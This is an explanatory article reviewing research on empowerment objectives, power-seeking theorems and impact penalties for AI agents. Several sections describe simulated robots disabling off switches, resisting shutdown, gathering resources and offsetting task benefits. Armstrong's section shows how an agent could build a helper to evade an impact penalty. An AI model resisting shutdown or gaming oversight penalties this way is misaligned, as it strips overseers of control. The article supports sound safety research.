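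The first test of the assistant used 554 competitive programming problems, with a second language model playing the programmer. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote at most ten tokens of its own. The comparison assistants included untrained models and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the assistant and Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, 17.6 per cent of the programs passed all their tests, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative. The advantage was smaller when a larger Llama model played the programmer and Qwen3-8B assisted. In that case 21.8 per cent passed, compared with 19.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

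The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant with ordinary training, is higher than its tables support. Averaged over the three assistant models, the improvement over the fixed-length versions is roughly 90 to 120 per cent, depending on the suggestion length and on which model simulates the programmer. No comparison included the simulated programmer working alone, so the results rank the assistants but don't show how much any of them helped.

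The 18 participants in the user study each worked on a short Python problem, either about a player crossing a grid with lava squares or about a keyboard with special keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the Llama assistant trained with the stopping rule, at a much looser threshold of about 0.06. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer them.

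| | With the stopping rule | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

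The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. People clearly found the first assistant less of a nuisance, but they still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. It also made fewer suggestions, so each participant accepted about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other assistant.

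It is harder to say whether the stopping rule made them better programmers, because Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant. The acceptance rate is a poor substitute. In their simulations with the larger Llama model as programmer, the programmer accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, against 32 per cent from the assistant with the stopping rule, but the untrained assistant led to far fewer correct programs (15.6 per cent against 28.2).

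The study also couldn't isolate the effect of the rule. The preferred assistant had extra training on code and made shorter suggestions, and participants never tried an assistant with the same training and a simple length limit.

### Who was in the tests

Across the four studies, 38 people worked with an assistant (the 20 pilots and the 18 programmers), and all the other users were software. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as pairing an assistant with a simulated user, which is accurate for most of the evidence but not for the pilots.

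None of these tests would have detected harm to a third party. The gridworld contained one person, and the lander had one pilot. The tag game included others, but they were opponents, and reducing their options was part of the helper's job. Each program in the coding study stood alone, so the study couldn't show the kind of harm Yang and colleagues give as an example, where a coding assistant's changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work. When Yang and colleagues added a bystander to a gridworld, they found that an assistant could help its user at the bystander's expense.

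### Do people want options, or what options are for?

The experiments all gave the user a goal, such as an apple, a landing site or a working program, and checked whether the assistant helped them reach it. Cannell proposes options as the objective for a far more powerful system, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as capable as a human in every area. He thinks a safe AGI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

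He extends the argument from shared means. He argues that over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost any goal begin the same way, by gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AGI that gained these things for people would therefore serve their long-term values without having to learn what those values are. He also expects that a selfish AGI would need to estimate its own empowerment and build models of itself and others. An altruistic AGI would use the same machinery but apply it to people's empowerment, so most technical obstacles to building it would also stop the selfish one. Even if this argument shows that such a system is feasible, it doesn't show that people would like the result.

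Cannell thinks such an assistant would help because much of what people value comes from empowerment. He counts curiosity, social status and even fun as ways of gaining control over the future, with sex as the main exception.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, disputes this in a comment on the article. He accepts that evolution made people want status and fun directly, because those wants tended to leave their ancestors with more options. But he rejects the claim that people want empowerment and learn that status or fun will get it for them, since people and animals do things for fun or out of curiosity long before they could know that it will empower them. "Humans really do want to have fun, and not suffer," he writes, and they want this as an end in itself.

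Byrnes (2022) argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that an AGI that maximises people's options wants something different for them from what they want for themselves. People gain money or influence partly to spend it on things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AGI that always wants them to have more options later would prefer that they never spend it, and would even have a reason to change them so that they no longer wanted to.

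Cannell replies that empowerment only has to match people's values over the long term. An AGI could aim to make people as empowered as possible by 2048, for example, and its objective would then not depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. For the short term, Cannell would add a learned model of what people want and of how they weigh the present against the future.

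Byrnes also objects that strong optimisation separates things that usually occur together. Friendship helps people cooperate, so today it tends to increase their options. But suppose an AGI invented a system of automatic contracts that coordinated people better than trust does. It could install the system, remove people's capacity for friendship, and leave them with more power by its own measure. Cannell doubts that an AGI would do this if its designers defined the humanity it is supposed to empower conservatively enough to rule out changing people too much.

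These repairs require much of the work that the objective was supposed to avoid. The designers would need a model of what people want in the short term, a rate at which to trade the present against the future, and a rule about which changes to a person are acceptable, and each of these requires knowing something about what people value. Byrnes suspects that, with good enough additions, the empowerment term would become unnecessary or even harmful, because an AGI that cared about human flourishing would already have a reason to give people more options when that helped them.

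## What does an AI do if it maximises its own options?

The first work on empowerment was about an agent's own options, rather than those of someone it was helping. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a guide that an organism could follow where evolution had not yet given it a more specific drive. The guide had to work for any species and look only a short way ahead, because evolution gives slow feedback and a single wrong move can kill. They proposed having more options as this guide, because many specific goods seem to amount to that. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach other promising places, rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more to choose from. In the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player is a well-known guide to how good their position is.

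### Balancing a pole without a goal

Their clearest demonstration uses a simulated cart on a straight track, with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, a controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Engineers normally give the controller the goal of keeping the pole upright. Klyubin and colleagues gave it only empowerment, which they calculated for each state in three steps:

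1. List every possible sequence of ten pushes. With two choices per push, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences.
2. Simulate each sequence from that state, with slight variations in the starting point, and record which of 101 narrow ranges the pole's final angle falls into.
3. Calculate the channel capacity from the sequence of pushes to the final angle.

The controller then works out which state each of its two pushes would lead to, and chooses the push that leads to higher empowerment. It repeats this at every step, and the pole stays up.

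An AI that maximises empowerment keeps the pole up because a pole that leans too far will fall whatever the cart does. All 1,024 action sequences then end with the pole at the same angle, so empowerment is zero. When the pole is near upright, different sequences tip it to different angles.

A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one. The controller never settles in such a state because no series of pushes can bring the system there and keep it there.

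The researchers did not tell the controller to balance the pole, but they did choose to count only the pole's angle as an outcome. Whether maximising options helps also depends on the task. It keeps the pole up because a falling pole leaves the controller with few options. But the lunar lander copilot, when given too large a bonus for options, stayed in the air instead of landing.

### The entropy of future paths

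Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a similar proposal in the language of physics. Entropy measures uncertainty, and they applied it to the paths a system might take from its present state over a horizon τ:

S = −Σ P(path) × log P(path), summed over all paths of length τ

A causal entropic force pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest:

force = T × gradient of S

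The number T sets how hard it pushes. The paths differ because random jolts, like those from heat, keep disturbing the system.

In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the centre of its box. It also made a cart swing up a hanging pole and hold it upright. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In another, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

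Wissner-Gross and Freer concluded that such forces might provide a general, "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reported that a single equation could describe intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball objected to their criticism at first, but after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, he decided that they had mainly been aiming at claims made outside the paper (*Stuck in the middle again*, 2013). He still found the paper itself interesting and sober.

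Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out a more serious problem with the mathematics. When the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same from every starting state. Suppose a particle moves left or right at each step on the flip of a fair coin. After ten steps, it has taken one of 1,024 equally likely paths. Its path entropy is 10 bits wherever it started, so no direction increases it and the force is zero. According to Kappen, walls don't change this as long as the particle bounces off them without losing energy, which is what the paper describes.

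His argument applies to any version of the theory that uses discrete time steps. In continuous time, path entropy becomes infinite, and the only repair he sees requires a reference process that the paper doesn't specify. He allows that the disc puzzles might work if part of the system is hidden, but this wouldn't fix the particle or pole examples. The simulated cart may well have balanced its pole, but the published formula doesn't explain why. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, adds that he had published the main relations a decade earlier.

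Kappen's objection doesn't affect Klyubin and colleagues' controller, because empowerment in their experiment depends only on the pole's final angle. Once the pole is bound to fall, all 1,024 sequences of pushes end with it at the same angle, even though they may move the cart along different paths. Empowerment therefore differs from state to state.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

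Both of these agents collect options because their designers built them to. An AI with a different goal might also collect options as a means to it. Bostrom (2012) argued informally for this kind of instrumental convergence, and Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into a theorem.

A robot stands at a junction with four exits. One leads to a state in which it is shut down, and the others lead to rooms A, B and C. It can't wait at the junction, and it stays permanently in whichever state it enters. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be that one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of reward draws, even though none of the rewards has anything to do with a survival instinct. With 99 rooms instead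 of three, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 99 in every 100 draws.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers to the four states, and shutdown has the highest number in six of them. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most rearrangements of any given reward function.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, so that each outcome in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger one. If a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards of the counterparts makes the larger set better. The larger set is therefore better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller set is. It is better under strictly more if it also contains an outcome that has no counterpart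 and could be the best.

Turner and colleagues give an example from the video game Pac-Man in which moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game at once, while other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

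### How far the theorem reaches

Shutdown is best a quarter of the time at the junction only because the robot optimises for the long run. If a lobby separated the junction from the three rooms and the robot optimised only for its next step, it would compare two states, shutdown and the lobby, and shutdown would be best half the time.

An agent's optimal action can also differ from the one that gives it the most power. Suppose an agent can go north to a lounge, where it can stay for good or walk on to a hall with two end rooms. It can also go straight to the hall. The agent can end up in three places from the lounge but only two from the hall, so the lounge has a POWER (attainable utility averaged over many reward functions) of 3/4, against 2/3 for the hall. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward draws, when the lounge is the best of the three places, and is otherwise a detour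 on the way to an end room. Turner and colleagues use an example with these values to show that seeking POWER is not the same as acting optimally.

Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose the designer of the junction robot gives shutdown a reward of 0.95, while the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal with a probability of about 86 per cent (0.95³). Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

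The theorem also assumes an optimal policy and a finite world that the agent observes completely. In most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in these settings too, but they caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." They also have no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER reduces the power of others.

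In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only desire is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

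Gallow draws the desires of an imagined superintelligence at random and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, and that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

The third bias matches what happens at the junction, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. A visitor who picks a museum with ten rooms over one with two has kept more options open without gaining power over anyone. Gallow also doubts that more options are always useful, since they take longer to consider and may cause resentment.

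One reply is that random desires can favour a common first step without favouring any particular plan. Suppose ten plans have independent random rewards, and nine of them begin with building a workshop. Each of those nine beats the tenth half the time, but the best of the ten begins with building a workshop nine times out of ten. How strongly random desires favour technology or survival therefore depends on how many good plans in the world involve either one, rather than on the desires themselves.

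Another reply is that gaining resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who gives this reply is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks how much power an agent would pursue. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this.

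Thorstad also doubts that advanced AIs would have goals crude enough to produce such behaviour. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI would do when given tools and a task. But his point that the theorem doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice for more options doesn't depend on that evidence.

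### When options are the objective

All these doubts concern options as a means to some other goal. They are much weaker when a designer makes an AI's own option volume its objective, because the AI then has no other goal for which more options might be useless or not worth the resources needed to get them. Seeking options can still set the AI back, but only if it loses other options in the process.

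Suppose the robot is at the original junction, without the lobby, and can also wait there. With a horizon of one step, it has five possible outcomes while it waits, or 2.32 bits. Once it goes through any exit, it has one, or 0 bits. A robot that maximises its own options therefore waits forever, and shutdown is never its best choice. If its rewards were drawn at random instead, waiting and shutdown would each be optimal for a fifth of draws.

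Real machines can do more while running than stay in one room, so they lose more options when they are switched off. An AI that maximises its own options will resist shutdown whenever it can, unless the shutdown falls beyond its planning horizon or is too short to matter. It will also gather money, energy and access to other systems, since each gives it more options.

An AI that maximises its own options may never use any of them. In the corridor with four rooms, the robot takes the key because this raises the number of places it can be after one step from four to five. If it walks into room 4, that number falls to two, because it can only stay there or step back out. With a horizon of one step, it therefore stays in the corridor and never uses the key. A longer horizon would let it move around, but it would still prefer one room to another only for the options each room leaves.

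In 2013, Gizmodo's interview with Wissner-Gross, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, presented his theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise. One way to try to counter the tendency to seek power is to penalise the AI directly for gaining it. Another is to keep a robot's own options in its objective and add people's options.

### Three kinds of empowerment in one robot

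Turner and colleagues cite work on two-player games in which an agent that minimises a human's empowerment becomes an adversary, and an agent that maximises it becomes helpful. Salge and Polani's 2017 proposal uses three quantities, one of which is the human's empowerment. Each corresponds to one of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority.

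Salge and Polani use the human's empowerment as a proxy for protection, since an injured or trapped person can do less, and the robot's own empowerment as a proxy for self-preservation, since a broken robot can do nothing. For obedience, they use the human's influence over the robot. They measure this as the information that the human's actions could carry into what happens to the robot, so a robot that ignores people scores zero, however capable it is.

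The three can conflict even in the corridor. If the robot has taken the key off its hook and goes wherever the person sends it, the person's influence depends on how many places the robot can reach.

| | Robot keeps the key | Robot hands over the key |
|---|---|---|
| Person's empowerment | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Person's influence over the robot | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Robot's empowerment | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
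| Total | 6.64 bits | 6.32 bits |

If the robot adds up the three quantities with equal weights, it keeps the key. The first and third rows cancel out, so the result depends on the person's influence, which is greater when the robot keeps the key because the person can then send it to more places. Rewarding obedience therefore gives the robot another reason to gain power for itself. The person may not mind sending the robot to fetch things from room 4, but they can't go in themselves.

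Different weights would change the result, and so would a strict ranking in the order of Asimov's laws. Under that ranking, the robot would hand over the key because the person's options come first. But it would also disobey a person who asked it to lock some of the doors for the night, because that would reduce the person's options.

A robot scored this way can do better by disabling its off switch. Suppose nobody has the key, and the person can either send the robot to one of four places or switch it off. The switch adds a fifth outcome, which raises the person's influence from 2 bits to 2.32, but while the robot is off, the person's influence and the robot's empowerment are both zero. With equal weights, and no change in the person's own options, disabling the switch raises the robot's average score if it would otherwise be off for more than about 7 per cent of the time. A robot scored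 only on the person's influence would still do better by disabling the switch if it expected to be off for more than about 14 per cent of the time.

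## Is it safer to preserve options than to maximise them?

A robot that maximises its own options always has a reason to gather more. A robot with an impact penalty instead has an ordinary task, such as fetching a box, and its score falls when it changes what it can still reach or achieve. Researchers designed these penalties to address the problem of side effects, which arises because designers can tell a robot what to do but can't list everything it should leave alone. A robot told to carry a box across a room might break a vase on the way because nobody told it to avoid the vase.

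We can describe such damage by the options it removes, without needing a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. Breaking the vase rules out every later task that needs a vase.

One experiment compared maximising options with preserving them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it when it arrives. A robot has to reach a goal square and can take the dish off the belt on the way. One version earned a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete. It took the dish every time, because no later task can use food that somebody has eaten. Another version earned no bonus for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible anyway, and it left the dish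 alone. The two versions did equally well at avoiding damage in the other tests.

Preserving options was safer than maximising them in that restaurant, but only because the researchers had told the robot what would happen by default.

### A vase in the way

An impact penalty needs a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of the difference between that state and the present one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this measure:

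relative reachability penalty = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(now, *s*), 0)

R(*x*, *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from state *x*. It equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. If γ is 1, every state the robot can reach counts fully, however far away it is. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a robot has to get from its starting place to a dock. The direct route takes one step but breaks a vase. A detour through a side passage takes two steps and leaves the vase intact. The robot can be in three places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes six states, all reachable from the start. Breaking the vase makes the three states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 3/6 = 0.5. The detour keeps all six reachable, so its penalty is 0. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is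 0.45 for breaking the vase and about 0.05 for the detour, because the detour leaves some states further away.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with a list of auxiliary goals. These goals are not the robot's task. They serve only to measure what it could achieve. The version in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is an average:

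attainable utility penalty = average over auxiliary goals of |Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, do nothing)|

Q(*s*, *a*) is the attainable utility for one goal after the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The vertical bars denote absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. The 2019 version divides the total change by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, instead of by the number of goals.

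Suppose the four auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, to have a pile of shards, to be at the start and to be at the dock. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 if not. Breaking the vase makes only the flower goal impossible, so the penalty is 1/4 = 0.25. The detour changes none of the four values, so its penalty is 0.

The robot's score is its task reward minus the penalty times a weight. If each step reduces the reward by 0.1, the direct route earns 0.1 more than the detour before the penalty. The robot therefore takes the detour when the weight is above 0.2 for relative reachability, or above 0.4 for attainable utility. A penalty also allows damage that the task requires. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

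If nobody had thought of flowers, the four goals would not have protected the vase. But Turner and colleagues found that goals chosen at random usually work. A random goal gives every state its own reward, including those with an intact vase. In the example, the highest of the six rewards goes to a state with an intact vase half the time, so the chance that this happens for none of five random goals is 1 in 32. In one of their simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

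Krakovna and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of penalising any fall in empowerment, because empowerment stays the same if the robot destroys one option and creates another. Relative reachability counts the loss of each state separately, so a new option can't make up for a lost one.

### Should the penalty cover gains?

Turner and colleagues penalise a robot for becoming more capable, as well as for losing abilities, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Suppose a person is about to switch off the robot in the example. If the robot does nothing, it can't achieve any of its four auxiliary goals. If it disables the switch, it can achieve all four. The average change is 1, four times the penalty for breaking the vase. A penalty for losses alone would be 0, because the robot has lost nothing compared with being off.

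The same reasoning applies to other kinds of power. Since most goals favour keeping options open, a robot with almost any task may have a reason to collect resources or access. Unlike a penalty for losses, a penalty for all changes discourages this. It also discourages the robot from switching itself off for no reason, since that would be a large change too.

Simulated robots behaved as this argument predicts. When Krakovna and colleagues compared a robot's options with those it would have had if it had never acted, robots penalised only for losing options disabled the off switch, while those also penalised for gaining options left it alone.

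Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, finishing the task ended the episode, so the robot could achieve nothing afterwards. The penalty for finishing was therefore 1, as large as the reward. When the penalty's weight was above 1, the robot never finished the task.

Even a penalty for gains can miss an attempt to avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot can disable its off switch either now or in the next step. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch later, so its attainable utility is almost the same whether it acts or waits. Turner and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary goal that earns 1 point for every step the robot stays on. With the discount in their experiments, 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. The penalty for disabling the switch should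 therefore be 250, but comparing disabling it now with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1. To correct this, they simulate the robot taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compare the result with doing nothing throughout.

### What should the robot compare with?

The starting state is the simplest baseline, and it works when only the robot changes the environment. It fails in the sushi restaurant because, when the diner eats the dish, the robot can no longer reach states in which the dish exists, and the penalty rises although the robot did nothing. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the dish before the diner eats it, which researchers call interference.

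The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the robot had never acted. The diner would have eaten the dish anyway, so the robot has no reason to take it. But suppose the robot's task is to take a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Once the robot has rescued the vase and collected its reward, every further step with the vase intact adds to the penalty, because in the baseline the vase is broken. The robot therefore puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Undoing the benefit of its own task in this way is called offsetting.

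The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the robot's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised once for moving the vase, and afterwards the safe vase is part of the baseline. However, delayed effects can go unpenalised. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in its latest step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate doing nothing further from both the state the action produces and the state inaction would have produced, and compare everything that follows.

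In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues showed that this repair is incomplete. In their example, a robot has to go to a shop. It opens the front door to leave, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the robot receives a penalty for opening the door, whether or not it closes it later. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. A robot that compared its effects with what would have happened if it had never acted would close it. The researchers recommended that baseline, having favoured the stepwise one two years earlier.

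Their change of mind exposes a difficulty with both baselines. The inaction baseline rewards a robot for undoing its effects, which is good when it has opened a door but bad when it has rescued a vase. The designer wanted the vase to survive but had no wish for the door to stay open. Neither formula accounts for this difference except through the task reward.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI could spill the coffee itself without a penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but it is specific to driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, which is how well an agent would perform if it always handed the decision to a human.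 This measures performance, not lost options, and using it in an impact penalty would also require predicting what the human would do.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. In each, the robot was supposed to avoid a different behaviour: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The full version of the method used the stepwise baseline, penalised both gains and losses in attainable utility, and simulated what would happen if the robot did nothing after each action.

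| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full attainable utility penalty | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
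| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between goals and states, so the table doesn't show that goals are a better measure. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures under matching baselines in the sushi, vase and crate worlds, and both did well in all three with the stepwise baseline.

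These worlds have only dozens of states, and each tests for a single side effect that the researchers already had in mind. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. When Krakovna and colleagues tried a related method on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

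SafeLife is a much larger test, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. Disturbing one pattern can set off changes far away. Its designers wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

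Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation there a year later. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. The task reward ignored damage to green patterns, which the researchers counted as side effects. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal, then trained on its real task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

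| Task | Side effects, as a share of the agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These reductions are useful, since the auxiliary goal contained no information about green patterns, but they are uneven. When the agent had to remove red cells, a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value did much better on side effects, although the agent earned less reward. That penalty failed when new cells appeared at random, and the agent usually earned nothing.

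Attainable utility preservation has an advantage over the simple penalty because it only lightly penalises changes the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other within *k* steps, the attainable utility of any goal differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For *k* = 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9 out of a possible 10. An agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back with only a small penalty.

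Adding auxiliary goals made the penalty work better in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife the agent did well with one goal and poorly with four or eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no firm explanation. They tested most agents in the same environments used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was weighted too heavily.

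Researchers still use parts of this work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for harmful effects only. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the attainable utility formula to language-model agents, but replaces attainable utilities with scores from overseers such as smaller models. Its penalty therefore no longer has to measure options.

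### Building a helper to avoid the penalty

Both formulas measure what the robot itself could do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that a robot can keep this measurement constant while a machine it has built does whatever is useful. He gives a simple example in *Appendix*, a blog post on how such a "subagent" could become powerful.

A robot has to get a blue button pressed at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one can teleport wherever it likes from then on. The designers don't want the robot to gain this power, so they choose an auxiliary goal that requires it, which is a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. At the start, the nearest teleporter is two moves away and teleporting takes a third. With a discount of 0.9, the attainable utility for the red button is 0.9³, or 0.73. Moving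 one step closer to a teleporter would raise it to 0.81. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove, and never gains the power to teleport.

Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The robot builds a helper without moving any closer to a teleporter, so its attainable utility stays at 0.73. Then it does nothing for the rest of the episode, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The robot collects its reward, and the helper, which has the same task, now has the power that the penalty was meant to prevent.

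A helper that can teleport could also carry the robot to the red button, which would raise the robot's attainable utility. Armstrong solves this by giving the helper a conditional instruction. If the robot heads for the red button, the helper should assist or obstruct it just enough to keep its chances unchanged. Otherwise the helper can do as it likes. The robot never heads for the red button, so the condition never applies.

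*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer account from 2020, examines the other baselines. The inaction baseline still constrains the helper somewhat, because if it were about to press the red button, the robot's expected reward for that goal would rise and bring a penalty. But the helper can stand next to the button, which the robot could not do without incurring a penalty. The penalty therefore still limits what the machines actually do, but no longer limits what they are able to do.

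A penalty for losses works better under this baseline. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it loses abilities and is penalised. But a penalty for losses does not discourage the robot from gaining power.

To fix this by counting the helper's abilities along with the robot's, designers would have to define what a helper is. Armstrong compares a machine programmed to go straight past the red button with a boulder rolling past it. Neither will turn, the machine because of its program and the boulder because of its momentum, and it is unclear why the designer should consider what one "could" do but not the other. The robot may not need a helper at all, since it could disable its own ability to turn and then walk past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

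One reader of *Appendix* objected that the robot should receive a large penalty when it builds a helper meant to weaken it later, unless the weakening is reversible. Participants in the same discussion also considered whether building a helper would bring a penalty anyway, because a helper would normally make auxiliary goals easier to achieve. Armstrong replied that the robot only needs to find one design that leaves its attainable utilities unchanged. With many auxiliary goals, such a design has to satisfy many conditions, but a more capable robot would be better at finding it. Another reader called the problem the main open challenge for impact measures, but thought that a better definition of the agent's own power might solve it.

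Designers could also use the task itself as the auxiliary goal. A helper is useful to the robot only if it makes the task easier, so the robot couldn't benefit from the helper without changing that measurement. But the penalty would also apply to ordinary progress, since each step towards the blue button makes the task easier. The designers would have to choose a penalty weight that permits such progress and still discourages the helper.

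Armstrong's hand-built examples show that a robot's plan can have a large effect on the world while the robot's penalty stays near zero. This matters most for capable systems, which designers would most want to restrain. The examples don't show how often a trained agent would find such a plan.

### Whose options does the penalty protect?

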